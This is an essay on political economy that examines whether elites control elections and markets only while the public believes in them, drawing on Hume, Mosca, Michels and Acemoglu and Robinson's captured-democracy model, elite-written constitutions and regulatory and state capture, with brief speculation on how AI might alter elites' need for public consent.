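# Whether elites use democracy and markets as tools only while the public believes in them, and what AI could change

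## The claim, its origins and its terms

In most large societies, including democracies, a small number of people make the most important decisions. Political theorists have asked for centuries why everyone else accepts this. For countries with elections and free markets, the textbook answer is that these people keep their positions only as long as voters choose to elect them or customers and investors choose to pay them. A more suspicious answer is that elections and free markets are tools a minority uses to control society, and that they work only while the population believes in them. On this view, artificial intelligence (AI) could destroy that belief or make it unnecessary, and the minority would then have little reason to maintain these institutions.

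Unpacked, the claim has four premises:

1. Elites can gain or keep control through elections and markets.
2. This works only while the public believes in them.
3. Elites will drop or empty an institution that no longer serves them.
4. AI could remove the belief, the need for it, or both.

A person can accept some of these claims and reject others. Someone may grant that money buys a great deal of political influence and still expect elections, courts and property law to bind the rich through the arrival of advanced AI. Someone else may think that elites would happily abandon elections, but that public belief never kept them in power, so losing it would change little.

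Most parts of the claim are old, but the part about AI is recent and combines two arguments from different sources. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on how people could lose influence as AI gradually takes over their roles, argues that states need citizens to take part willingly in the state's work as well as to vote, and that even a totalitarian state needs people to staff its security apparatus. *Polarization by Design* (2025) models elites who need majority approval for what they want and can pay to shift public opinion. In the model, a single elite does best by pushing society towards maximum polarisation. AI speeds this up by making persuasion cheaper, while competition between elites can reverse it. Elites may therefore not need public belief if AI does the work of citizens, or they may still need it but no longer be limited much by it if AI makes opinion cheap to shape.

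### Words for power

An elite is a small group whose wealth, office, weapons or organisation gives each member far more influence than an ordinary citizen has. In a town with one large employer, the elite is the plant's owner and perhaps three or four others with ready access to the mayor. De jure power is power that formal rules allocate, such as the vote. Every adult resident, including the owner, has one vote for the council. De facto power comes from wealth, force or organisation rather than formal rules. The owner has far more of it than ordinary residents, because a remark about moving production elsewhere can change the council's mind about a tax.

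Elite capture means that a public institution serves a small group instead of the people it exists to serve. For example, a planning board might approve whatever the plant's owner wants to build and make everyone else wait. A nominal institution keeps its legal form but no longer affects important decisions. The council would be nominal if the regional government handed planning, taxes and policing to a development agency under the owner's control, and the council still met every month but discussed only minor matters such as Christmas lights.

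The difference between a captured institution and an empty one, which decides nothing, matters for the third premise. An institution is worth capturing only because its decisions count, so its captor has good reason to keep it strong and to keep the public obeying it. Political economists who model "captured democracy" have this sort of lasting arrangement in mind. An elite that now controls a working institution would therefore need some positive reason to let it become empty, such as an easier way to get the same decisions.

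The Sicilian jurist Gaetano Mosca (1939), in *On the Ruling Class*, thought legal forms came second to de facto power. When a hereditary caste has a legal monopoly of office, he argued, its families must already have held every source of power in that society, or the legal claim would have set off the most bitter struggles. The Scottish philosopher David Hume gave the law more weight in his 1741 essay *Of the First Principles of Government*. He argued that a class can own much of a country's property for several ages and have no share in governing it, because people are attached to their old constitution and would not back a usurpation. But if that class has even a small legal share of power, it can expand that share until its power matches its property, as in Hume's example of the House of Commons. On his account, a legal foothold is valuable to the wealthy because other people respect it.

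### Rule by opinion

The essay's main argument concerns that respect. The governed outnumber their governors, so force is always on the side of the governed. Since the few govern anyway, something other than force must support them, and Hume concludes that it can only be opinion. He applied this to despots as well. A Roman emperor might drive his unarmed subjects like animals, but he had to lead his praetorian guard like men, by their opinion.

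Hume argued that fear cannot be the original source of a tyrant's power. By himself, a tyrant can hurt only the people near him. People farther away fear him only because they think others will carry out his orders, and those others must have some reason besides fear to begin doing so. Hume made the same argument about the hope of reward, since nobody looks to a man for favours unless he already has some authority.

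Hume named three opinions on which government rests: that it is useful and about as good as any other that people could easily set up, that the rulers have a right to power, and that owners have a right to their property. Markets depend on the third. Mosca later described this dependence as a historical sequence in *Elementi di scienza politica*. In early agricultural societies, the strong rule and use their power to take the land. Wealth replaces military valour as the mark of the ruling class only after the law protects property so well that owners no longer need their own armed men. From then on, wealth becomes a way to gain power. Mosca observed that where society forbids fighting with weapons but allows fighting with money, the best positions go to those who have the most money.

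Hume offers an old and respectable argument for the second premise, but the modern claim is about the whole population and his argument is broader. He says opinion gives a government security when it prevails among the population generally "or among those who have the force in their hands". For the emperor, the guard's opinion was enough. Hume's reasoning therefore supports the modern claim only where the people with the weapons share the population's beliefs or cannot act without its help. It also assumes that force is on the side of the governed, which depends on numbers and arms. If that changed, his conclusion would no longer follow.

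Hume also thought that belief constrains those who rule by it. In *Of the Origin of Government*, a later essay, he compared two absolute rulers. The sultan was master of any individual's life and fortune but could not impose a new tax. The king of France could tax as he pleased but would have found it dangerous to attack his subjects' lives and fortunes. Each ruler's power rested on opinion, so he could not use it to override other opinions that were held as deeply. By the same logic, politicians who govern because people believe in elections have to hold them, and have to leave office after at least some of their defeats. Describing democracy as a tool of elites tends to obscure these constraints on them.

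### Three meanings of "credible"

To believe in democracy or markets is to find them credible, which loosely means being confident that an institution does what its rules promise, for example that votes decide who governs. But people who call an election credible may mean any of three things.

They may mean that the election is rightful, so the winner deserves obedience. This is legitimacy, the belief among the governed that an institution has the right to be obeyed, and Hume's early name for it was "opinion of right". They may instead mean that other people will follow the result. The loser concedes and the police take orders from the winner, each partly because they expect everyone else to do the same. Game theorists call this coordination, where everyone's best action depends on what they expect others to do. Hume described it when he remarked that a tyrant's reach depends on "the presumed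 opinion of others". Or they may mean that the election is hard to revoke, because the people in office would face serious consequences if they cancelled or ignored the next one. Economists call this kind of promise a credible commitment.

Suppose a poll found that most citizens thought rich donors decided every national election. If "credible" means rightful, the elite is already in trouble because people no longer hold the belief on which its control rests, though scholars since Max Weber have disputed whether obedience depends on such beliefs at all. If "credible" means that others will comply, the elite could keep control for years. Every citizen can privately think the election a sham and still obey the winner because everyone else seems about to. The elite is in danger once people discover how many others agree with them, and it may then lose control very quickly. Private opinions could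 therefore be the same a week before a collapse as they were ten years before it.

If "credible" means "hard to revoke", the claim comes close to contradicting itself. Under the third premise, elites can drop elections as soon as elections stop serving them, but then elections are not credible and the public is wrong to trust them. One way to resolve this is to say that elections are hard to revoke only for a time. Rulers may find it very hard to end them while they need workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and easy once they do not. That version is consistent, but it depends almost entirely on how AI changes elites' need for other people. It also implies that, until that need ends, elections constrain the elites who supposedly use them as tools.

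### More than a trick

Mosca gave the tradition its best-known term for beliefs of this kind, the "political formula". He wrote in the *Elementi* that no ruling class is content to justify its power by the mere fact of having it. It looks for a moral and legal basis in doctrines its society already accepts, and this basis is its political formula. For example, a Christian king reigns as the Lord's anointed. Chinese mandarins governed because people supposed that they interpreted the will of the son of heaven. Officials in the United States get their powers, directly or indirectly, from voters, whose votes count as the sovereign will of the people.

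Mosca did not think that any of these formulas was true. He pointed out that nobody has ever seen the deed by which God gave certain families the right to rule, and that a careful observer can easily find that an election does not usually express the will of the majority, however wide the suffrage. But he flatly denied that the formulas were swindles, because he thought they met people's real need to govern and feel governed on the basis of a moral principle and not only of force. The philosopher Herbert Spencer had called the divine right of elected assemblies the great superstition of the present, as the divine right of kings had been that of the past. Mosca did not dispute this but thought it incomplete. He wanted to know whether a society could hold together without some such superstition, or whether a general illusion is itself a social force that cements a people's political unity.

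In *Gaetano Mosca's Political Theories*, the legal scholar Claudio Martinelli (2009) quotes Mosca's claim in his first book, the *Teorica dei governi* of 1884, that the formula does not shape the political class and that the class always adopts whichever formula suits it best. Martinelli finds that this borders on cynicism and exaggeration. Mosca is more careful in the *Elementi*, where he argues that the formula has to rest on the particular beliefs and strongest feelings of the group in which it is in force, or at least of the politically dominant fraction of that group. On that view, an elite can choose only a formula that fits existing beliefs, so it could not suddenly replace popular sovereignty with the mandate of heaven because the mandate had become more convenient.

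Those beliefs do change. Mosca listed the ways in which ruling classes fall, and one begins when new ideas upset the habits of thought that keep the masses obedient. This supports the second premise, though his accompanying examples are new religions, rediscovered learning and foreign contact, changes that mostly take generations.

Antonio Gramsci, the Italian communist who wrote his main work in Mussolini's prisons, developed this idea further with his concept of hegemony. A class is hegemonic when other classes consent to its leadership because they have absorbed its view of the world as common sense from schools, churches and newspapers. Police and courts remain available to coerce those who do not consent. Gramsci also thought that a leading class has to form alliances and concede some of what its followers want in order to secure this consent. Because this kind of belief shapes what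 people take their own interests to be, it is harder to change than an opinion about elections, which a person might revise after one scandal. A fall in measured trust might therefore do little harm to an elite that has hegemony in Gramsci's sense.

### Using an institution and benefiting from it

The word "tools" also suggests that somebody is using them on purpose, which is sometimes true. Hume described the Crown's influence over elections to the Commons as a deliberate expense, affordable because the Crown had to exert it only once in seven years. He thought no skill, popularity or revenue could have sustained that influence if the Crown had needed to win the people over on every vote. *Polarization by Design* is in effect about what happens when winning people over becomes less expensive. Mosca wrote that a rich man in the United States had far more influence than a poor one, even with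 universal suffrage, because he could pay the penniless politicians who ran the public administration.

But an elite can also benefit from an institution that nobody is deliberately directing. The political theorist Natasha Piano (2020), in *Elites and Democracy*, points to Mosca's further argument in the *Teorica* that the poor do not sit in parliament because they lack the capital to run for a seat. The cost of a campaign keeps them out without anyone having to pay a bribe. Observers at the time found such points unremarkable. When Mosca entered the *Elementi* for a prize of the Accademia dei Lincei, Italy's leading learned academy, one reviewer remarked that everyone knew plutocracy, or rule by the rich, was troubling the new parliamentary state.

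Robert Michels provides the clearest case because he looked for oligarchy among people who opposed it. He was a German sociologist and former member of the Social Democratic Party who had moved to Turin, where he came to know Mosca. His 1911 book examined the most left-wing parties in Europe, mainly the German, French and Italian socialists. As Piano reconstructs the argument, a party must hold together to win elections, which requires a bureaucracy and the money to run it. When the party is short of money, members with private means pay the bills and gain a hold on the organisation that they do not give up. Michels called the general pattern the iron law of oligarchy. He wrote, "Who says organization, says oligarchy," meaning that organisation gives the elected power over their electors and delegates power over those who sent them.

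Socialist parties were a good hard case for Michels to study, because if parties that existed to fight the rich came to depend on rich members, parties friendlier to the rich should have done no better. "Iron law" is still too strong a name for a finding about a few mass parties before the First World War, and the part of the mechanism that depends on wealthy deputies doesn't apply to a party funded by small dues or public money. But Michels does show that control by a few can develop from the ordinary work of contesting elections, without anyone intending it.

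Intention is often hard to establish. Mosca wrote that priestly hierarchies have tended "consciously or unconsciously" to monopolise learning, and he did not say which. He also observed that in long periods of calm the members of privileged families come to feel that they have almost an absolute right to command. Such people believe the formula that justifies their rule, rather than using it as a tool on others.

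The third premise depends on which of these descriptions fits. An elite that uses elections deliberately will watch what it gains from them and abandon them when the gains fall, whereas people who merely benefit, and who sincerely believe elections are legitimate, may stay loyal even after they stop benefiting. However, an institution can also lose its power without anyone deciding that it should. If important decisions move elsewhere, donors and lobbyists will follow them, and a parliament can be left with only nominal power. Evidence that elites gain from elections therefore supports the first premise but does little to show whether they would abandon elections.

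### Piano's rereading of the Italians

The standard history in English-speaking political science treats Mosca, Michels and the economist Vilfredo Pareto as founders of an "elite theory of democracy", which holds that minorities always rule, that the masses are unfit to rule, and that democracy is only a choice between competing teams. *What Is Democracy Beyond Elections* (Piano 2025), an extract from the book *Democratic Elitism*, argues that this gets their purpose backwards. In Piano's reading, the three Italians were trying to contain plutocracy, and their central point was that elections are an instrument of representation, not of democracy. Elections structurally favour the wealthy, because anyone who wants to win office and then deliver on promises has to cooperate with other elites. Calling elections democratic hides this and raises expectations they cannot meet. Disillusioned voters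 then turn against elections as such, or towards a demagogue who can say that the people have spoken.

Mosca's early work gives Piano's reading considerable support. In the *Teorica* (1884), as she reports it, he attacked the liberal idea that a state can be neutral between rich and poor. He argued that soldiers keep order, which stops the poor from using their numbers but leaves the rich free to use their money. He called this arrangement an insurance policy for the rich, and proposed redistribution and payments to poor candidates to cover their campaign costs. He was already making the market half of the modern claim, including the suspicion that supposedly neutral rules are not neutral.

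Mosca's record in parliament fits less well. He won a seat in 1909 and aligned himself with the liberal-conservative right, and Martinelli recounts that he led passionate debates against both universal suffrage and proportional representation. Piano attributes this to his fear of what a wider vote would do in Sicily, where the mafia could manage it for the rich behind a façade of legitimacy. That may well be true, but a conservative who simply distrusted the voters might also have found it useful to give that reason. In *Modern Machiavellians Reconsidered*, a review of the book, the political theorist Robert Jackson (2025) is largely persuaded by her account and notes that Maurice Finocchiaro and Joseph Femia had partly anticipated it. He also wonders whether a fuller treatment of Mosca's political formula would help.

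Piano's reading of Mosca departs from the claim about belief over the political formula. On her reading, the inflated belief that elections are democracy damages elections. A public that expected less of them, and had other majoritarian institutions to hold the wealthy in check, would have less cause to turn on them. If she is right, the second premise is wrong as it stands, because elections could survive the loss of that illusion and might be sturdier for it. In his answer to Spencer, Mosca was much less sure that a society can do without its illusions. If AI exposed how little votes decide, Piano would have grounds to hope for repair, while Mosca's answer to Spencer suggests he would have feared for the political order itself.

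Mosca's own view of parliaments also changed. In the 1923 edition of the *Elementi*, published shortly after Mussolini took power, Mosca wrote that representative government had given people more legal protection against domination than any other system. Two years later he told the Senate, in a speech that Piano quotes, that he had always criticised parliamentary government sharply and now almost had to regret its fall. He had not withdrawn his account of who wins elections and how, but after seeing a government throwing off the restraints of parliament, he had come to think those restraints were worth having even when a minority ruled.

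## How a minority can keep control under majority voting

The privileges of a rich minority often survive even after a poor majority wins the vote and should be able to end them. In *Persistence of Power, Elites and Institutions*, the political economists Acemoglu and Robinson (2006) noticed more generally that economic arrangements can survive changes of constitution. Colombia had eight constitutions in the nineteenth century, Peru nine and Bolivia eleven, but in much of Latin America the terms on which peasants worked for landlords changed little after colonial rule. They explain this with a mathematical model in which a new constitution gives the majority de jure power and the rich respond by buying more de facto power. The published version (Acemoglu and Robinson 2008) drops some simplifying assumptions and reaches much the same results.

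### A contest in every period

The model has M landowners, who are the elite, and a far larger number of citizens, who work for them. The two groups disagree about wages and about the regime. Landowners want nondemocracy and what Acemoglu and Robinson call labour repression, which holds wages below the level a competitive market would set. Citizens want democracy and competitive wages. Each period runs in the same order:

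1. Every landowner decides how much to spend on influence, for example on lobbying, bribes, control of a party or paramilitaries. The elite's power is φ times the total, so φ is the amount of power that one unit of money buys.
2. Chance settles how well the citizens organise. Their power is a random number, ω, plus a fixed amount, η, if the country is a democracy. η represents the vote, and also the help that political parties give citizens in acting together.
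3. The stronger side chooses the wage rules for this period and the regime for the next one.
4. Landowners and workers receive their incomes, and a new period begins.

The 2008 version lets citizens buy power, which the 2006 version did not, but they still don't because there are so many of them. Suppose labour repression moves 1,000,000 a year from 10,000 workers to 10 landowners, so that each worker loses 100 and each landowner gains 100,000. A worker who gives 50 to oppose it has only a tiny chance of deciding the contest, and saves just 100 if it works. A landowner who gives 50 to support it has about the same chance and stands to gain a thousand times as much. Acemoglu and Robinson take the idea from the economist Mancur Olson and from Mosca, who wrote that a minority is organised because it is a minority.

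Landowners have a milder form of the same problem. Each would like the others to pay, and whoever pays gets a smaller share of the benefit when there are more landowners. The model therefore predicts that small elites control politics more often than large ones. In the 2006 version, the elite has the most control in the outcome where a single landowner pays for everything.

### Why the vote may change nothing

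Each landowner goes on spending until one more unit of money brings in just one unit of expected benefit. Let θ(N) be what each spends in a nondemocracy and θ(D) what each spends in a democracy. Let G be what a landowner gains if the elite wins. Finally, let f be the probability density of ω, which measures how much a little extra power improves the elite's chance of winning. The two conditions are:

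φ × f(φMθ(N)) × G = 1 in a nondemocracy

φ × f(φMθ(D) − η) × G = 1 in a democracy

G is the same in both, because the prize is always low wages now and nondemocracy next period, whatever the regime is today. φ is also the same, so the two values of f must be equal. Acemoglu and Robinson assume that f has a single peak. Landowners stop spending somewhere on its downward slope, where no value of f occurs twice, so the terms in brackets must be equal as well:

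φMθ(D) − η = φMθ(N), and therefore θ(D) = θ(N) + η/(φM)

If there are 10 landowners (M = 10), each unit they spend buys 2 units of power (φ = 2), and the vote gives the citizens 4 units of power (η = 4), then each landowner spends 4/(2 × 10) = 0.2 more in a democracy. Together they spend 2 more, which buys 4 units of power and offsets the vote. If each landowner spends 0.5 in the nondemocracy, the elite has 10 units of power and wins whenever the citizens' power without the vote, ω, is 10 or less. In the democracy, each landowner spends 0.7, so the elite has 14 units. The citizens have ω + 4, so the elite still wins whenever ω is 10 or less.

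Acemoglu and Robinson call this result invariance, because the odds of low wages in any period are the same whether or not the country is a democracy. Citizens still win better wages and a democracy whenever ω is high enough. The vote costs landowners 0.2 each and gains citizens nothing. Since spending on influence produces nothing, the country as a whole is worse off, and Acemoglu and Robinson suggest this as one reason why democratisation has often failed to bring growth. In their earlier work, where elites extend the vote to avert revolution, democracy was reliably better for citizens.

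The elite cancels the citizens' gain exactly only if φ is the same in both regimes, the cost of influence rises in proportion to the amount bought, and democracy adds a fixed amount to the citizens' power. The first condition is the least plausible, because a working democracy usually makes it harder to hire gunmen or buy politicians. If φ fell from 2 to 1 in a democracy, the landowners in the example would have to spend 14 in total instead of 7 to keep the same odds, and they would settle for worse odds. The elite then offsets only part of the citizens' gain, and a country that is already a democracy is more likely to stay one. I trust this partial offset more than invariance because it holds under more realistic assumptions.

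### How strong a democracy has to be

Over a certain range, a larger η hurts the citizens. A landowner deciding how much to spend today also considers what democracy would cost tomorrow, and a larger η means having to spend more to offset democracy. Landowners therefore spend more now to avoid it, and in the baseline model this more than offsets the increase in η. A modest strengthening of democracy can leave the elite in control more often than before, although this result depends on the same special assumptions as invariance.

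The effect reverses once η is large enough to outweigh the lowest possible value of ω. That value can be negative, which represents periods when citizens are so disorganised that the landowners would win without spending anything. Suppose it is −6. With η = 4, the citizens' power in a democracy can still fall to −2, but with η = 7 it never falls below 1. In the second case, a landowner who expects the other nine to spend nothing gains nothing from a small contribution, because it cannot change the result. If nobody contributes, the elite never wins and democracy is permanent.

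Even then, democracy may not become permanent. If every landowner expects the others to keep paying, it may be worthwhile for all of them, and the old contest continues. Acemoglu and Robinson conclude that whether democracy becomes secure "may depend on expectations". These are the landowners' expectations of one another, and citizens' confidence in democracy plays no part.

The model implies that reformers should change several things at once. Besides giving citizens a large advantage, a new democracy can lower φ by suppressing political violence and keeping old elites from taking over the parties. It can also reduce the gains from power, for instance by making it easier for workers to leave for other jobs. Acemoglu and Robinson cite England's Glorious Revolution of 1688 as a success, because it strengthened Parliament and also abolished privileges and trading monopolies. It is an odd example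 for a theory about majorities, since few people in England could vote, but it shows political and economic reform reinforcing each other.

### Captured democracy

In the model so far, the side that wins the contest chooses both the wage rule and the regime. An elite strong enough to set wages can therefore also abolish democracy, so a democracy that serves the elite cannot last. Acemoglu and Robinson change this by assuming that a regime is harder to overturn than a wage rule. To end a democracy, the elite must now beat the citizens by a margin, ξ.

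Suppose the elite's power is 14, and it must exceed the citizens' power by a margin ξ of 3 to end the democracy. If the citizens have 10, the elite sets wages and ends the democracy. If the citizens have 16, they set wages and keep it. If they have 13, the elite can impose low wages but cannot change the regime. In this middle case, called captured democracy, a country can hold elections for many periods while its labour rules suit the landowners.

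The model even predicts that landowners will get the wage rules they want more often in a democracy than in a nondemocracy. The margin ξ protects whichever regime is in place. In a nondemocracy it already protects the landowners, so a little more spending adds little to the regime's safety. In a democracy it works against them, and the same spending raises their chance of ending democracy by more. They therefore spend much more in a democracy, and even when they fail to end it, their extra power often wins them the wage rules. This prediction requires that f fall over its whole range, so that larger values of ω are always less likely than smaller ones. Without that assumption, capture may be milder.

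In this account, landowners would rather be rid of democracy, because keeping control takes fewer resources without it. They tolerate it only while they lack the extra power to end it. This supports the third premise, that elites will drop an institution that no longer serves them. It complicates the first premise, because the elite keeps control despite elections rather than through them.

If democracy gives citizens low wages more often, they need some other reason to choose it when they win. The 2006 version assumes that they value democracy in itself, perhaps for ideological reasons, or for other benefits it brings. In the 2008 version, the benefit is control over public services. Whoever holds office at the start of a period decides which services the state will provide, before the contest over wages. In a democracy the citizens make that decision, so under a captured democracy they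 might get the clinics they want and still be unable to raise their wages.

### The South, Latin America and Liberia

Acemoglu and Robinson describe their three sets of historical cases as illustrations of the model, not tests of it. They chose places where economic arrangements had outlasted political change. The vote made more difference elsewhere, and they cite nineteenth-century Britain, where democratisation led to important changes in policy.

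Their fullest example is the American South. After the Civil War, former slaves gained the vote, but the planters kept their land. The historian Jonathan Wiener followed the 236 richest planter families of 1850 in five Alabama counties. Of these, 110 were still in the elite in 1860, and 101 were in 1870, after the South had lost the war and slavery had ended. Alabama's Black Code of 1865 punished vagrancy and made it an offence to entice workers away from their employers, while Ku Klux Klan violence kept black workers on the plantations. Federal troops withdrew in 1877, and Southern states then used poll taxes and literacy tests to take the vote from black people and many poor whites. Southern income per head fell from about 70 per cent of the national average before the war to around half, and stayed there until the 1940s.

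Much of this fits the idea that de facto power can make up for lost de jure power. But the planters went beyond outspending voters. They used violence and their control of state politics to take the vote away again, or in the model's terms, to lower η. For most of the period, democracy had largely ended for the people whose labour was at stake, so the term "captured democracy" fits the South less well.

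The system broke down after the Second World War, when several of its supports failed together. Black workers left the region in large numbers. Cotton-picking machines arrived in 1949 and were picking half the crop in the main cotton states by the end of the 1950s. The civil rights movement organised people whom the old order had kept apart, and the Voting Rights Act of 1965 restored their de jure power. As Acemoglu and Robinson put it, black workers had become harder to trap in the South and less necessary to the landowners' profits.

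Colombia comes closer to captured democracy. Its Liberal and Conservative parties had dominated politics since the mid-nineteenth century. In 1958, after a civil war, they agreed to divide the legislature equally and take turns at the presidency for 16 years, and in practice the arrangement lasted until the mid-1980s. A new party, the Unión Patriótica, won 14 seats in the national legislature in 1986, but by 1988 killings had destroyed it. Amnesty International reported that more than 500 of its members, including a former presidential candidate, had been murdered, most likely with the involvement of soldiers and officials. Colombians went on voting, but parties that might have represented peasants and workers could hardly compete. Acemoglu and Robinson only conjecture that this political dominance kept rural labour cheap.

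Their evidence from Central America is weaker. They report that 48 of the region's presidents, including 25 of Costa Rica's, descended from one sixteenth-century conquistador, Cristóbal de Alfaro. Anyone whose line survives for four centuries has a great many descendants, so the figure suggests a closed upper class but doesn't measure how much power it had.

In Liberia, the descendants of freed American slaves made up between 3 and 5 per cent of the population by the 1960s. Their True Whig Party dominated politics from the 1870s until a coup in 1980, and forced labourers still made up about a quarter of the workforce in the early 1960s. Acemoglu and Robinson treat the country as fully democratic from 1944, when the party first had to deal with voters from the interior, but this seems generous. The official count in the 1927 presidential election gave the winner about 240,000 votes, although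 only about 15,000 people had the right to vote, and the party still relied on intimidation and corruption after 1944. The case therefore shows that an elite can keep control after the formal rules change, but not that it can do so when elections are honest.

### Constitutions written on the way out

The model takes η as a given feature of democracy, but in practice somebody decides how much a majority's votes will count for, and often it is the outgoing elite. The political scientists Albertus and Menaldo argue in *Authoritarianism and the Elite Origins of Democracy* (2018) that most new democracies begin under rules that dictatorships designed to protect their own insiders.

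They classify democracies by who wrote the constitution. They count a country as a democracy if it elects its legislature and executive, has more than one party, and does not always return the same party to power. They call a constitution autocratic if the country drafted and adopted it wholly under authoritarian rule. Between 1800 and 2006, 80 of 122 transitions to democracy (66 per cent) took place under an autocratic constitution. The share rose from 55 per cent before 1950 (18 of 33) to 70 per cent since. In 26 of the 80 cases, the democracy later annulled the inherited constitution.

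The provisions that protect old elites are mostly technical. Unequal electoral districts give some votes more weight than others. Constitutions have also reserved seats for appointed senators, banned parties of the left, protected former officials from prosecution and required large majorities for any amendment. Chile returned to democracy in 1990 with several of these provisions in place. In Myanmar the army gave itself 25 per cent of the seats in parliament, the share it needed to block constitutional change. An elite protected by such rules has less need to outspend the majority, because the rules already limit what the majority can do.

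The count of 80 is only a rough measure of elite bias. Argentina and Peru account for five cases each because they repeatedly lost and regained democracy. The count also includes Italy in 1946, Poland in 1989 and Romania in 1990, although Albertus and Menaldo accept that the old elite there had done little to rig the rules, which the new democracies soon replaced. But they exclude Portugal's 1976 constitution, which the army heavily influenced, because the country adopted it in the year it became a democracy. Even if a third of the 80 did not favour the old elite, about four in ten transitions would still have begun under rules that did.

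*Dealing with Dictators* (Albertus and Menaldo, 2014) discusses the objection that a majority would not go on obeying such rules. The political scientist Barbara Geddes argued that pacts made during a transition explain little because nobody can enforce them afterwards. James Fearon similarly argued that minorities who expect to grow weaker may do better to fight now than to accept constitutional promises that the majority can later break.

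In the book, Albertus and Menaldo reply that these constitutions help to enforce themselves. High thresholds for amendment make them hard to change legally. A government that ignored an inconvenient clause would weaken respect for other laws and for its own authority, and would alarm other groups that might be next. A constitution also makes violations easy to recognize. If the government commits one, the army and its allies each know that the others have seen it, so they can more easily act together, if necessary by a coup. The 26 annulments show that this protection can fail. Not all of the other 54 constitutions were successes either, since democracy itself collapsed first in several countries, including Argentina and Peru.

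Albertus and Menaldo report that democracies with inherited constitutions score poorly on including the wider population in decisions but quite highly on checks on those in power. They also argue that democracies on average redistribute no more than dictatorships do, and that democracies become more equal when they shed the old rules. Sweden is one of their main examples. It became a democracy in 1911 with a limited franchise and an indirectly elected upper house, and they find that it stayed relatively unequal until it had removed the last of its inherited rules later in the century. The timing fits their argument less well than this suggests, because Sweden replaced its old constitution only in 1974, after decades of Social Democratic government had already built much of the welfare state. The earlier franchise reforms may have been what mattered, or strong unions and parties may have overcome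 rules that would have held back a weaker majority.

Albertus and Menaldo also differ from Acemoglu and Robinson over what elites want. The landowners in the model all have the same interests and always prefer nondemocracy. In real dictatorships, however, a new faction can seize power and take elites' property, and a dictator's allies can imprison or kill him. Elites who can write the rules may therefore choose democracy because it is safer. If so, they have a reason to keep elections even at some loss to themselves, and the third premise holds less widely than the model suggests.

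Elites sometimes write balanced constitutions. In *Constitutional Origins and Liberal Democracy*, a global analysis covering 1900 to 2015, Negretto and Sánchez-Talanquer argue that new constitutions tend to strengthen liberal democracy when several elites with different social bases agree on them. None of these elites can be sure of governing, so they all want protection from whoever does. This is compatible with much of what Albertus and Menaldo find, since their worst cases are constitutions that one side imposed while it still controlled the state.

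### Where belief could enter the model

Acemoglu and Robinson's equations contain no term for what citizens believe about elections. The citizens in the model know how often the elite will win and what wages will follow, but knowing this does not help them. Taken literally, the model contradicts the second premise, because a minority can control a democracy even when its citizens know that it does. The elite's control comes from its money, its small numbers and the citizens' difficulty in organising.

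In the version with captured democracy, citizens' attachment to democracy does matter, but in the opposite way from what the claim predicts, because it keeps democracy going against the elite's wishes. If citizens stopped valuing democracy, they would no longer choose it when they had the power to choose, and the landowners would get the cheaper regime they prefer.

Some numbers that the model treats as fixed may still depend on beliefs. Votes give citizens power only if officials count them honestly and soldiers obey the winner. If confidence in elections collapsed and η fell to zero, the landowners in the example could save at least the extra 0.2 each. They would win about as often as before, or slightly less often, because they would have less reason to fear democracy and so would spend less to avoid it.

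People who had given up on elections might turn to strikes and protests, which would raise ω. A sudden rise could defeat the landowners, because they have to choose their spending before they know how well the citizens will organise. If the landowners expected a lasting rise, they would offset it as they offset η, unless it became too large to be worth offsetting.

A loss of belief would do the elite more lasting harm if it lowered φ, the power the elite gets from each unit of spending. Money gives landowners power only when legislators, party workers, sheriffs and gunmen do what they are paid to do, and when other people respect the property that the money comes from. If they stop, φ falls, and in the baseline model the elite wins less often. The second premise can therefore be true in the model's terms, but mainly of the people whose cooperation the elite buys. Hume's emperor likewise depended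 on the opinion of his guard. AI that could do the work of such people might raise φ without changing what anyone believed.

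## How markets turn wealth into political control

The landowners in Acemoglu and Robinson's model buy power at a fixed rate, but the model does not specify what they buy or whose money they spend. In a market economy, much of the money comes from firms. A firm can win over the agency that regulates it, pay politicians to shape the law, or use the profits from a dominant market position to protect that position. There is good evidence that firms do all three. It is less clear that they are using free markets to gain control, because much of what they buy is protection from competition.

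### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture is elite capture of a regulator by the industry it oversees. In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the classic statement of the idea, the Chicago economist George Stigler argued that industries usually want regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Many economists at the time assumed that governments regulate industries to protect the public. Stigler pointed out that a government can pay firms subsidies, keep out new competitors, hold back rival products (butter producers wanted restrictions on margarine) and enforce a common price. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines, was one of his examples. It had not allowed any new trunk airline to start up since its creation in 1938.

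Passengers, like Acemoglu and Robinson's workers, each lose too little to make a fight worthwhile. Stigler added that voters decide about everything at once, whereas buyers in a market decide only about the things they buy. Even people who never fly therefore have a say in airline licensing, and hardly anyone has reason to study it. Parties need votes and money to win, so they will listen to an industry that can supply either.

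He tested the idea on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Railways wanted low limits to hold back a competitor, and farmers with trucks wanted high ones. Limits were higher where farmers owned more trucks, and where railways carried goods over long distances and so had less to fear from trucks. They were also higher where the roads were better, which makes sense on engineering grounds. The test shows organised interests shaping regulation, but farmers were a large group of ordinary voters, so it is weaker evidence of control by a few.

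Capture can also end. Congress deregulated the airlines in 1978 over the objections of most large carriers, and the Civil Aeronautics Board closed a few years later. Stigler's theory explains well why the airlines had protection for forty years, but it is much weaker at explaining why they lost it.

### State capture

A firm that pays legislators to write a rule has captured part of the state, whereas one that bribes a customs officer gets around an existing rule. Joel Hellman, Geraint Jones and Daniel Kaufmann drew this distinction in *Seize the State, Seize the Day* (2000), a World Bank study of formerly communist countries, and tried to measure state capture.

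In a 1999 survey, interviewers questioned managers at more than 3,000 firms in 22 countries. Few managers will admit to buying a law, so the interviewers asked about payments by "firms like yours" and how much such payments by others had affected the manager's own business. The survey covered six practices: the sale of parliamentary votes, presidential decrees, criminal court rulings and commercial court rulings; corrupt dealings at the central bank; and illicit donations to parties. A country's capture score is the share of firms reporting a significant effect, averaged over the six practices.

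The average score was 20 per cent. Azerbaijan scored 41, Moldova 37, and Russia and Ukraine 32 each, while Hungary and Slovenia scored 7. In countries where capture was common, firms that paid for laws grew faster than their competitors and felt more secure in their property rights, although business as a whole did worse. Paying brought no such advantage where capture was rare. The buyers were often new private firms. Large old enterprises with ties to the state already had influence without paying for it, while newcomers bought for themselves the legal protection that the state failed to give everyone.

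These are managers' impressions at one moment, and a fast-growing firm can afford more bribes, so the growth figures do not prove that capture caused the growth. A low score also does not necessarily mean that citizens controlled the government. Belarus scored 8 and Uzbekistan 6, but their presidents held so much power that private firms had little chance of buying any. Firms have reason to buy parliamentary votes only where those votes count, and several of the high-scoring countries, including Moldova, Ukraine and Latvia, held competitive elections. This fits the first premise, that elites can gain control through these institutions, better than Acemoglu and Robinson's account does, because here firms buy votes within the elected body itself.

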